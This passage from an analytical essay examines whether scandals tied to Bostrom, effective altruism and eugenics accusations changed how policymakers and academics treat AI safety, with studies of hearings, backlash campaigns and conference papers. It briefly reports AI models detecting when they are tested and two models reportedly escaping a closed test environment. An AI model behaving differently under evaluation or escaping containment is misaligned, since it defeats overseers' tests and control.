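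The other members of the field have more to fear from the loss that Hussinger and Pellens found among former collaborators. People who have worked with the founder may make up much of the senior staff in a field of 100, but they are a small minority in a field of 2,000, where most newcomers have no connection to the founder. Fear of association is therefore less likely to damage the whole field as it grows.

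As a field grows, researchers also have other people to cite. Azoulay and colleagues found that after a paper was withdrawn, the older papers it had cited gained about 6 per cent in citations, apparently because researchers went back to work they still trusted. Someone who wants to write about losing control of AI without citing Bostrom can now cite Hinton or Bengio, whereas twenty years ago there were few alternatives.

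Two of the findings suggest opposite outcomes for AI safety. Fashionable topics, of which AI safety is one, lost the most after a withdrawal. But many AI safety researchers are computer scientists, and Widmann and colleagues could not detect any penalty in computer science and the other fields with few women. The second finding is probably the better guide to the effects of a personal scandal, although people may react differently to racism than to sexual misconduct.

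Public doubts about motives may fade more slowly than researchers' fear of association. People who know AI safety through two or three famous names may judge the whole field by them, even when it has thousands of members. Those doubts should weaken only as other researchers become equally well known. Opponents may keep using the scandal just as much, because an old email remains easy to quote and they have more reason to quote it as the field gains influence.

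## Have the controversies changed how policymakers treat AI safety?

If policymakers cared about AI safety's links to eugenics, some would probably say so when they criticise the field, or the field would lose access to them after a scandal. Neither test is perfect, because a minister who finds an adviser's views on race repellent can stop inviting the adviser and never say why. But politicians and officials have often attacked people in AI safety since 2023, sometimes very harshly, and their stated reasons are on record.

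### Eugenics in hearings and debates

The eugenics charge rarely comes up in official settings. No American legislator, British peer or member of the European Parliament is known to have cited eugenics as a reason to distrust warnings about AI.

The nearest example came from a civil-society group, Fidutam. In late 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a series of meetings called the AI Insight Forums and collected written statements. In *AI Insight Forum Statement*, Bell wrote for Fidutam that effective altruism "finds its roots and leadership" in Bostrom and two other men, and alleged that all three had documented ties to racism or racial prejudice, citing Bostrom's apology in a footnote. The allegation was about racism rather than eugenics, and the statement exaggerated Bostrom's role, since he did not found effective altruism.

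Even Bell did not ask Congress to ignore AI safety, and told senators that they did not have to choose between present harms and future ones. Fidutam took advice from the Future of Life Institute and had put members of Stanford's AI alignment group on its task force. Janet Haven, who ran the research institute Data & Society, was less accommodating and urged lawmakers to respond to their constituents' concerns "rather than to unverifiable risks". Her objection was about evidence, so it would apply regardless of who first thought of the risks.

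The House of Lords debated the dangers of AI twice in January 2026. Lord Fairfax, who opened the first debate, asked ministers to protect humanity from risks "including extinction", according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026). The Green peer Baroness Bennett said she began from "some scepticism" because she thought human-level AI was heavily hyped and language models might never reach it, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). Three weeks later, peers discussed a moratorium on superintelligence. The Bishop of Hereford argued that wisdom is worth more than intelligence, according to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Hereford speaks in debate on establishing moratorium on super-intelligent AI* (2026). This is about as close as either debate is known to have come to the critics' complaint that the field worships intelligence.

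The Brussels think tank CEPS (2024) called longtermism flawed and was relieved that the EU's AI Act did not mention human extinction, although Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had alluded to it in a 2023 speech. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) said they take long-term risks seriously but see "analytic weaknesses" in a debate dominated by superintelligence. When a European Parliament committee discussed Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026, members worried about hacking and gaps in EU law, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.

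### Access after Bostrom's apology

The field's access to government grew in the year after Bostrom's email came out. In July 2023, six months after his apology, a Senate subcommittee heard testimony on AI regulation from Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* shows. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum post meant to record only the remarks about existential risk, covers a large part of the hearing because there were so many. In November the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety, and Britain and the United States both announced safety institutes.

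This rules out a large loss of access but not a small one. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six weeks before Bostrom's apology, and politicians suddenly wanted to hear from anyone who could explain what was coming. They might have listened more if the email had not resurfaced. The affair may also have affected who spoke for the field. Senators heard from two eminent computer scientists and a chief executive but not from Bostrom, who had written the best-known book on superintelligence, though they might have made the same choice anyway.

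California's veto of SB 1047 is another rough test of whether the controversies affected policy. The bill, sponsored by AI safety groups, would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it three months after the Guardian published its article about Manifest. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the most expensive models, whether or not people used them for anything risky. Large technology companies had lobbied hard against it, and nothing suggests that the Manifest controversy influenced his decision.

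### Politico and the congressional fellows

The first big controversy over effective altruists in Washington was about money. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, summarises Politico's finding that Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation, one Democrat and two Republicans, each had an Open Philanthropy-funded fellow working on AI or a related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the July hearing and had since proposed licensing for AI developers. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

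Politico's sources called this a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. They also feared that attention to distant dangers would divert Congress from rules that would restrict the companies sooner. The arrangement was legal, because a 1970 law lets non-profits pay for staff on loan to the government, and scientific societies have long placed fellows in Congress. Lazzaro compares the arrangement with ordinary lobbying, on which Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million in 2022.

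The complaint was reasonable, because a senator who asks a fellow whether AI could cause a catastrophe should know who pays the fellow and what the funder believes. That would be true even if Bostrom had never written his email. The fellowships continued despite the publicity. In 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* made much the same complaint about the Horizon Institute, which runs a fellowship programme and started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy.

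### The objections to Paul Christiano

In December 2023, members of both parties on the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency setting up the American AI Safety Institute. They complained that NIST had been secretive about its research grants and had not announced a competition for them. One possible recipient was the RAND Corporation, a think tank with links to effective altruism.

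The following March, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST employees were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano. He had helped invent the standard method of training language models on human feedback while at OpenAI, then started a project to test new models independently of the companies that make them. VentureBeat's anonymous sources said staff feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism could compromise the institute's "objectivity and integrity". One source also said that NIST had rushed him through the hiring process on the orders of the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo.

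The VentureBeat story rests on at least two unnamed people, so nobody outside NIST can tell how many colleagues they spoke for. They reportedly worried about scientific independence and fair hiring. VentureBeat mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, but not Bostrom or eugenics, when it explains why effective altruism has a bad reputation. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that he understood why careful measurement scientists were nervous about "hypothetical risks". He also thought Christiano "extremely qualified" for some of the institute's tasks, such as judging whether AI could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon.

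Raimondo appointed Christiano in April. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* overstates his role, because he became head of AI safety under the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly. Nobody seems to have reported that any staff carried out the threat to resign.

The institute's real trouble began with the change of government. In February 2025 planned layoffs at NIST threatened to gut it, because most of its staff were new and still on probation (Fortune, 2025). The same month Vice-President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". In June the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the institute's name. The administration wanted American companies to move faster, and would have wanted this regardless of effective altruists' views on heredity.

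### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He insisted that the people building AI fear extinction by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt.

Coxon was not a senior figure. In an interview reported in Axios' *Scoop*, he said he had worked at Anthropic for only four months, though the headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) gives three years. He left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, so he did not stand to gain financially from promoting the company. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he expected the race to force companies to cut corners. He also said that models now routinely detect when they are being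 tested, which makes the tests harder to trust.

Other researchers had said similar things to much smaller audiences. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

Colleagues also backed Coxon. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Politicians in both American parties responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", while Bernie Sanders was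 already working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

### The campaign against effective altruism

The Trump administration responded the following week. On 14 September, Donald Trump told Jensen Huang, head of the chip-maker Nvidia, that AI would not take over the world and "the whole thing is a hoax". The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks, Trump's former AI chief and still an adviser, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose regulations would handicap the United States against its competitors. Scribner (2026) collects these remarks in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's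 new AI bogeyman*. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complaining about "sanctimonious rhetoric" used to bully the armed forces into submission.

None of these officials is reported to have mentioned eugenics, race science or Bostrom. Michael's word "dystopian" comes closest, but he was talking about people who fear AI.

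Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells AI software to the American military, gave the fullest version of the case in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026). He compares effective altruists to Lenin's vanguard, a small group who think they know humanity's future and may force everyone else to comply. He also complains that their moral outlook gives no priority to one country or even one species, and mocks their concern for shrimp. This objection is almost the reverse of Gebru and Torres's accusation that the same movement ranks people by intelligence.

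### Who promoted it?

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston examined the campaign on Twitter. Johnston used keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets, identified dozens of accounts promoting the attacks, and sorted their posts into nine lines of argument. Some called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tied AI safety to the "woke left". Others attacked METR, the organisation that grew out of Christiano's testing project, or argued that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for some time, and all spiked immediately after Coxon resigned.

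Many of the busiest accounts belonged to people or groups with an interest in the outcome, including the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future, a political fund that AI investors and executives launched in 2025 with more than $100 million. Johnston concludes that people close to the industry and the White House largely generated and amplified the backlash while accusing safety groups of running a paid influence campaign.

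The ties to industry are well supported, but coordination is harder to prove. Johnston searched for accounts already making these attacks, so the sample cannot show what share of all criticism they produced. Even without anyone organising them, opponents of regulation would have responded to a post with over 100 million views. Some of the most frequent posters had no known connection to the industry, and a few on the left dismissed the warnings as industry hype. Johnston is not neutral, since he founded the Midas Project, which campaigns for tighter scrutiny of AI companies. He acknowledges that AI safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism too.

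The campaigners were looking for anything that would embarrass AI safety, and Bostrom's 1996 email was easy to find online. They may have neglected it because it would be hard to call a movement both "woke" and racist. Most of the campaign's audience was also on the right, where an accusation of racism over the email would have persuaded fewer people than the threat of losing to China.

### The critics on the left

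Nathalie Maréchal brought the argument about eugenics to policy circles that September. Her essay *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026) describes a "cult of AI" whose believers want to build all-knowing machines, upload their minds and hand the world to posthumans. The essay relies partly on Gebru and Torres's work on TESCREAL, which traces those hopes to eugenics. But Maréchal's main warning is about power, because she thinks billionaires such as Elon Musk mean to make ordinary people superfluous and replace democracy with rule by the rich.

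Maréchal's complaint that the argument has not spread is also useful evidence of its limited reach. Maréchal writes that most "political and media elites" avoid the subject, and that people who work on policy take this silence to mean it is unimportant. Some of Maréchal's colleagues in civil society say the acronym itself puts them off.

Other critics on the left focus on economics. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced effective altruism because it justified hoarding wealth. Williams (2026) takes the danger of superintelligence seriously, but *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* argues that effective altruists have grown too close to the AI companies and too willing to let machines inherit the future. He wants "humanists" to lead the opposition instead.

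Trump's officials attack effective altruism to prevent regulation, while Maréchal wants policymakers to push back against the companies, which would probably mean more regulation. A legislator who accepted all of Maréchal's argument might listen less to longtermists and still vote for a strict AI bill.

### The accord, the bills and the Paris Call

Two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leading AI companies. The accord's commitments are voluntary. "Super Intelligence" is now the administration's term for all AI (Arnold & Porter, 2026, *What's In A Name? Executive Order Directs Agencies To Say 'Super Intelligence'...*). On 3 December the White House said that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's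 AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

Independent checks on AI companies resemble Christiano's work before he joined the government, though the idea may not have come from him, since auditing is common in other industries. Still, the administration had just denounced effective altruists when it adopted a measure they had long recommended.

Members of Congress have proposed going further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, though most of it would take 18 months to start. None is law, and the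 SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer.

In November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but the agreement sets no deadlines, and the United States and China did not sign it (The Next Web, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*).

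These developments are modest as regulation, but they are strong evidence that the field has access to policymakers. Governments were discussing its central worry at the highest level, in the United States only weeks after a campaign to discredit the people who had raised it. The developments are weaker evidence that policymakers trust those people, because the companies signed both agreements themselves and a senator can propose a regulator after reading Coxon's post without having met a longtermist.

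### Public opinion

Forlini suggests that hostility to AI grew during the administration's campaign, and cites a Politico poll from September 2026 in which 63 per cent of Americans said that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The poll alone does not show that hostility grew. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey from May 2023, which worded the question differently, 61 per cent of Americans already thought AI could threaten humanity's future.

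People seem to care more about the subject than they did. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research which suggests that AI rose more in public importance in the week after Coxon's post than in the previous year. Politicians have little reason to act on an opinion that many people hold but few think about, so this change may matter more than the 63 per cent.

Some of the hostility is about data centres and electricity prices rather than extinction. Lichtenberg reports that 64 per cent of Americans opposed building data centres rapidly and that 77 per cent worried about electricity prices. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania had both moved to restrict new data centres that summer. Lichtenberg also warns of an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. The enormous audience for Coxon's post is therefore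 not evidence that he was right. No pollster appears to have asked whether people had heard of the link between AI safety and eugenics, or whether it affected their view.

### What explains the gains and losses?

Advances in AI are the best explanation for AI safety's growing influence. Politicians started asking about catastrophe after ChatGPT came out, and European legislators returned to the subject when Mythos proved good at hacking. In July 2026, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed test environment, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support ways of pacing development. These events gave officials reasons to worry about AI even if they did not trust effective altruists.

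Partisanship and industry money explain most of the losses. Forlini notes that most effective altruists are on the left, which makes them an easy target for a Republican administration. The administration also feared that slower development would help China and hurt a stock market that AI shares had driven up. But partisanship does not explain everything, since Cruz, a Republican, was alarmed and the Republican governor of Texas had turned against data centres.

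The FTX fraud did more damage in Washington than Bostrom's email. Bankman-Fried had been one of the largest political donors of 2022, and his political fund spent over $10 million on the failed congressional campaign of Carrick Flynn, who had worked at Bostrom's institute. When FTX collapsed, politicians had to explain why they had taken his money. Scribner's guide to effective altruism and VentureBeat's report on NIST both discuss Bankman-Fried but do not mention Bostrom. Even so, the fraud did not keep the AI safety field out of Senate hearings eight months after the collapse.

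The controversies over race may still have influenced policymakers indirectly by making it harder for AI safety and AI ethics groups to campaign together. Bell blamed effective altruism's "unfortunate ties" for some of the infighting between them, and said it had presented Congress with a false choice. Legislators find it easier to put off a decision when the experts who want regulation are quarrelling. But the two camps also compete for money and attention and disagree about which harms are urgent, so they would probably have quarrelled anyway.

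## Have they changed how academics treat AI safety?

Safety research has become much more common at the leading AI conferences since Bostrom's apology in January 2023. Scholars in other fields more often study AI safety as a social movement, and some trace it to eugenics. AI researchers and these scholars read different papers and rarely work together, so the controversies could have harmed the field's standing with one group but barely affected it with the other.

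### Growth at the conferences

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at annual conferences, which reject most submissions. *Whose Safety?*, which Silva and Serena Oduro published in November 2026, analysed 69,290 papers accepted by ten of these conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three language processing and three AI ethics.

One language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. A second model then checked that safety or ethics was a main goal of the paper and recorded its methods, the harms it mentioned and any reference to race. This left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

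The conferences did not shun AI safety. They accepted 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of the total, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 per cent. Safety's share was 1.5 per cent in 2023, the year of Bostrom's apology, and 4.0 per cent in 2024, when Gebru and Torres published their paper. Ethics papers stayed between 5 and 7 per cent, and safety overtook them in 2025. The success of ChatGPT probably accounts for most of safety's growth, which might have been faster without the controversies.

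Three topics make up 72 per cent of these papers: how models work internally, how to attack models to find their weaknesses, and how to train them to behave as intended. Only 28 papers deal mainly with scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological weapons or the control of untrustworthy AI. A reviewer can accept a paper on a new way of reading a model's internal states without believing that AI might kill everyone. In Suchman's terms, the conferences have granted AI safety pragmatic legitimacy, but their decisions are weak evidence of what reviewers think of its founders.

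### The eight papers that mention race

Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race in their titles or abstracts, compared with 442 of the ethics papers, and none of the eight mentions Black communities. Six mention race only as a category in a dataset. Of the other two, one presents a method for interpreting image generators and tests it on bias, and the other uses Indigenous ideas to discuss the control of advanced AI.

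Silva and Oduro use the work of Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican writer and theorist, to explain this. Wynter argues that the modern West treats one kind of person, the well-off white man, as if he were all of humanity. Silva and Oduro think AI safety does the same when it calls extinction a catastrophe and racial discrimination mere "bias". They cite Gebru and Torres for the history, and argue that the movement's idea of intelligence comes from a eugenic tradition of ranking human worth. They therefore see the neglect of harm to Black people as "not an accident".

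Silva and Oduro drew three expectations from Wynter's theory and said which results would contradict each one. They expected research on racial harm to stay out of the conferences where safety was growing, safety researchers to take their evidence from models rather than people, and papers to describe racial harm as bias. All three expectations held. This is good evidence of a pattern, but it does not identify the cause. Silva and Oduro collected no data on who trained or funded the researchers who wrote the papers, or whether those researchers had any connection with transhumanism. Someone who thought engineers study machines and leave discrimination to other researchers would have made the same three predictions.

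### What counts as safety?

The count of eight also depends on how Silva and Oduro sorted the papers. They told the models to put work on social bias in language models under ethics, unless it treated bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced systems. A study of a chatbot's racist answers would therefore usually be classed as ethics and left out of the count of safety papers that mention race.

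Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and offer three checks that they say do not depend on the sorting. One of these, how often safety papers mention race, does depend on it. Another is based on vocabulary. Only three of the 254 papers that focus on race describe the harm in safety terms, but a paper about racial bias can hardly avoid words typical of ethics papers, such as "bias" and "fairness". The third check, on where the papers appeared, is sounder. The three ethics conferences published 2.5 per cent of all the papers but 55 per cent of those that focus on race.

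A broader definition of AI safety would greatly increase the share of safety papers that mention race. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simple view that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Under that definition, the ethics papers would also count as safety papers, and 450 of the combined 6,408, or 7 per cent, would mention race. That is about nineteen times the share that Silva and Oduro report from the same set of papers.

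They reasonably chose the narrow definition because AI companies use it in the policies that commit the companies to act when a model becomes dangerous. Most of those policies set no threshold for racial discrimination, though Nvidia's and Cohere's cover some discriminatory harms.

### Division of labour and the habits of a discipline

Much of the silence is due to what the papers study. A researcher trying to find out how a model stores facts, for example, has little reason to discuss race. Only 2 per cent of the papers on models' internal workings mention any harm to people, compared with 22 per cent of those on attacking models and 26 per cent of those that evaluate harm and trustworthiness.

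A division of labour between safety and ethics research cannot excuse all of the inattention to race, though. Silva and Oduro cite studies which found that filters meant to remove toxic language also penalise speakers of African American English. That is a side effect of a safety measure, so one might expect safety researchers to study it, but the studies were published as ethics research. None of the 91 safety papers that evaluate harm and trustworthiness makes race a substantial topic, even though Silva and Oduro define that group to include work on biased outputs.

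Machine-learning conferences also publish little about race from anyone. The study's totals imply that at most about one in forty ethics papers at the four machine-learning conferences focuses on race. At FAccT, the main conference on fairness and accountability in computing, nearly one paper in ten does. A eugenic lineage in AI safety cannot explain why so few ethics papers at machine-learning conferences focus on race.

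Silva and Oduro did not record mentions of race in the reliability papers, which cover topics such as making an image classifier robust to bad lighting. They already have these papers and could use them to test their explanation further. If race comes up as rarely in them as in the safety papers, the silence probably comes from engineering in general. If it comes up much more often, the critics' explanation would become more plausible.

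Burrell and Metcalf (2024) suggest another cause in *Introduction for the special issue*, which opens the First Monday issue containing Gebru and Torres's paper. They argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. Such pressure could discourage work on race in both fields, whatever their origins.

### Who works with whom

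The gap between safety and ethics also appears in co-authorship. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences. They used the keywords to class papers and authors as safety, ethics or mixed. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together.

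They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors in the same field, safety or ethics, a tendency sociologists call homophily. A chain of co-authors could connect 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher in five steps or fewer, compared with 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the field labels at random. The two groups are therefore more separated than chance would produce.

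Roytburg and Miller also call the connection between the fields fragile, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between them. But the figure was still 52.9 per cent when they shuffled the labels, so most of this dependence on a few people comes from the network's general shape, in which some researchers have a great many co-authors. More than half of the 4,564 authors had used the terms of both fields.

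The two studies differ on what counts as safety research. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 papers in their dataset with papers in Roytburg and Miller's. Their models gave the same label to 81 per cent of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as ethics, but to only 27 per cent of those classified as safety. They placed most of the remaining safety papers under reliability or general machine learning. Claims about how large AI safety has become, or how isolated it is, therefore depend heavily on how researchers classify the papers.

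Roytburg and Miller suggest two disagreements behind the gap. Ethics researchers complain that talk of distant catastrophe takes money and attention from people AI already harms. Engineers complain that demands for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model. Neither complaint depends on AI safety's origins. The network combines data from 2020 to 2025, so it cannot show whether collaboration fell after the controversies. Roytburg and Miller trace the field to Bostrom and Yudkowsky without mentioning Bostrom's email, which is a small sign that computer scientists still treat him as an ordinary founder.

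### A community outside the university

Sociologists and other scholars of technology have paid more attention to how AI safety recruits and organises people. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

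These activities support each other. A student might read *Superintelligence* with a campus group, find the forums, take a job at an AI company to reduce the danger, and read safety papers posted on those forums. Donors pay for much of this, and Bankman-Fried's Future Fund helped the community grow quickly in 2022. Its members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they influence what other people believe about AI.

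This account explains AI safety's distance from other scholars without reference to heredity. People who find their reading, colleagues and jobs through one network have little need to consult scholars outside it, such as sociologists. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly argues that researchers who built their own institutions escaped academia's faults but may have lost some of its strengths.

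Ahmed and colleagues may make the AI safety community sound more united than it is. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts in the field and reports more opposition than expected to the field's standard views, such as the belief that a takeover by misaligned AI is the main threat.

The paper appeared in the same issue of First Monday as Gebru and Torres's, and later writers often cite the two together. But its introduction begins its account in the early 2000s, with effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk, and does not mention eugenics. A scholar can accept that AI safety is a close-knit community without accepting that it has a eugenic purpose.

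### Who cites the eugenics argument?

Gebru presented the argument to a technical audience more than a year before she and Torres published it, in a 2023 talk on eugenics and AGI at the Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning. *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment* (2023) cites the talk.

Nobody seems to have counted citations of the paper by discipline, but there are examples of how scholars use it. Silva and Oduro rely on it to explain their results, while most of the others use it to support weaker claims. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, cite it for the criticism that AI safety's ties to effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism keep outsiders out. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* includes it in its references, but its argument does not depend on the history. In research on politics and the media,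 it can serve as a source for the point that AI's enthusiasts and the people who predict doom have a lot in common.

Some people who cite the paper may agree that AI safety descends from eugenics, but many make arguments that do not depend on that claim. A raw citation count would therefore exaggerate support for it.

Technical researchers have seldom answered in print. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied 3,555 papers, half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from safety researchers. They used a language model to rate how closely each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. They found no serious engagement in 95.4 per cent of the papers. Only 59 papers tried to combine the fields' problems while addressing their disagreements.

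Another 32 papers rejected or tried to discredit the other field, 26 of them from ethics and six from safety. Even if all 26 had accused AI safety of eugenics, which is unlikely, they would make up only 1.5 per cent of the ethics papers. Forty per cent of safety papers mention ethics, usually in passing, while 25 per cent of ethics papers mention safety.

The exact numbers are uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves rated 272 of the papers and at first agreed with the model only moderately. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their ratings, so the improvement doesn't independently confirm the model's ratings. Their collection also leaves out social media and LessWrong, where much of this argument takes place. But these problems don't overturn the main result, that most researchers ignore the other field in their papers, because the majority is too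 large.

### From 2023 to 2026

*Views on AI aren't binary*, written in 2023 and revised in 2024, is a useful record of the dispute at its most public. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some AI ethics researchers objected that the letter focused on speculative dangers and neglected the harm that companies were already doing.

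The paper lists complaints from both sides, and the claim that concern about AI risk is rooted in eugenics was one of many against AI safety. Critics also said that the field had poor evidence for its forecasts, consisted mostly of well-educated white men, had conflicts of interest and took a disproportionate share of the funding. Safety researchers called the attack on their ideology unfair. Some people inside and outside the field added that it lumped distinct ideas together, and that preventing a catastrophe would be worthwhile whatever else its advocates believed. The paper suggests that much of the dispute came from disagreement about how likely AI is to escape control.

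By 2026 some of the same people were attending conferences together. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI brings both fields together. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers, most of them recruited through its annual meeting, and interviewed 17 of them. The respondents worked on technical questions, social effects, governance or philosophy, and 77 identified with more than one of these areas.

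The groups largely agreed in their ratings of how serious four possible harms were, including human extinction and biased decisions. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines the least. In explaining this, interviewees spoke of supervisors who discouraged research with human participants, mistrust of interviews as evidence, and not knowing whom to approach in another field. They did not blame the movement's history. One philosopher thought the two sides used different methods but had the same "mental structure".

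People who attend a joint conference are probably friendlier to the other side than those who stay away. The survey was also about research methods and had no questions about race or eugenics. It shows that many researchers can work together, but not that they have forgotten or rejected the accusation. No one seems to have surveyed academics about whether the link to eugenics affects their opinion of AI safety.

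### Philosophy and the social sciences

Philosophers have engaged with AI safety more directly than most other humanities scholars. Harding and Kirk-Giannini discuss what the field should include, which suggests they don't consider it disreputable. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examine the unstated assumptions behind predictions of an AI catastrophe. Scholars who reject those assumptions can criticise AI safety without mentioning its historical links to eugenics.

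Researchers in science studies, which examines how scientists and engineers produce knowledge, tend to ask how AI safety became so influential. UC Santa Cruz (2025), announcing a talk by Ahmed, asked how speculation about AGI had grown from a "niche thought experiment" into something policymakers treat as inevitable. Silva and Oduro draw on Black studies to criticize the field on moral grounds, arguing that it claims to protect humanity but has left out Black people.

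AI safety has therefore gained less moral legitimacy among these scholars than it has gained influence in computer science. The difference is hard to judge because nobody has extended Silva and Oduro's work on conferences to humanities and social science journals. Even without the eugenics argument, many of these critics would distrust the field because it is close to AI companies and relies on a few rich donors.

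### Jobs, grants and university centres

There is very little evidence on whether the controversies have affected academic careers. Nobody seems to have published figures on how departments treat job applicants who work on AI safety, and there is no documented case of a university refusing to hire one because of the field's links to eugenics. The Future of Humanity Institute is the best-known centre to close, but its trouble with Oxford began before Bostrom's email resurfaced.

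The evidence on funding is a little better and suggests that AI safety is doing well. Ahmed and colleagues report that academic groups had begun attracting large donations. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees said that at the joint conference "the safety groups have money and presence", while another, who reviews grant applications, saw funders becoming more open to research on AI's social effects. These are two people's impressions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study funding but think it may be one of the main causes of hostility between the fields.

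Some of the money also supports criticism. Silva did most of the work for *Whose Safety?* during a fellowship at Black in AI Safety & Ethics, an organisation that covers both fields.

Researchers could look for an effect on citations with the methods that Widmann and colleagues used to study scientists accused of sexual misconduct. They could compare citations of Bostrom's older papers, before and after January 2023, with citations of similar papers by other writers on AI risk. The comparison would have to allow for the surge of interest after ChatGPT, and it would miss academics who still cite Bostrom but would no longer invite him to speak.

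## How did genetics deal with its eugenic past?

Genetics had much closer links to eugenics than AI safety has had, and geneticists have been dealing with them since the Second World War. They first changed the names and aims of their institutions. Later they set aside money to study the ethics of their work, and recently they have investigated their history and apologised for it.

### Shared founders, chairs and money

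Arthur Balfour, a former British prime minister, welcomed delegates to the First International Eugenics Congress in 1912 and became the first president of Britain's society of geneticists in 1919. His successor, the Cambridge geneticist Reginald Punnett, belonged to the Eugenics Education Society. In an early textbook, Punnett wrote that permanent progress was "a matter of gametes, not of training".

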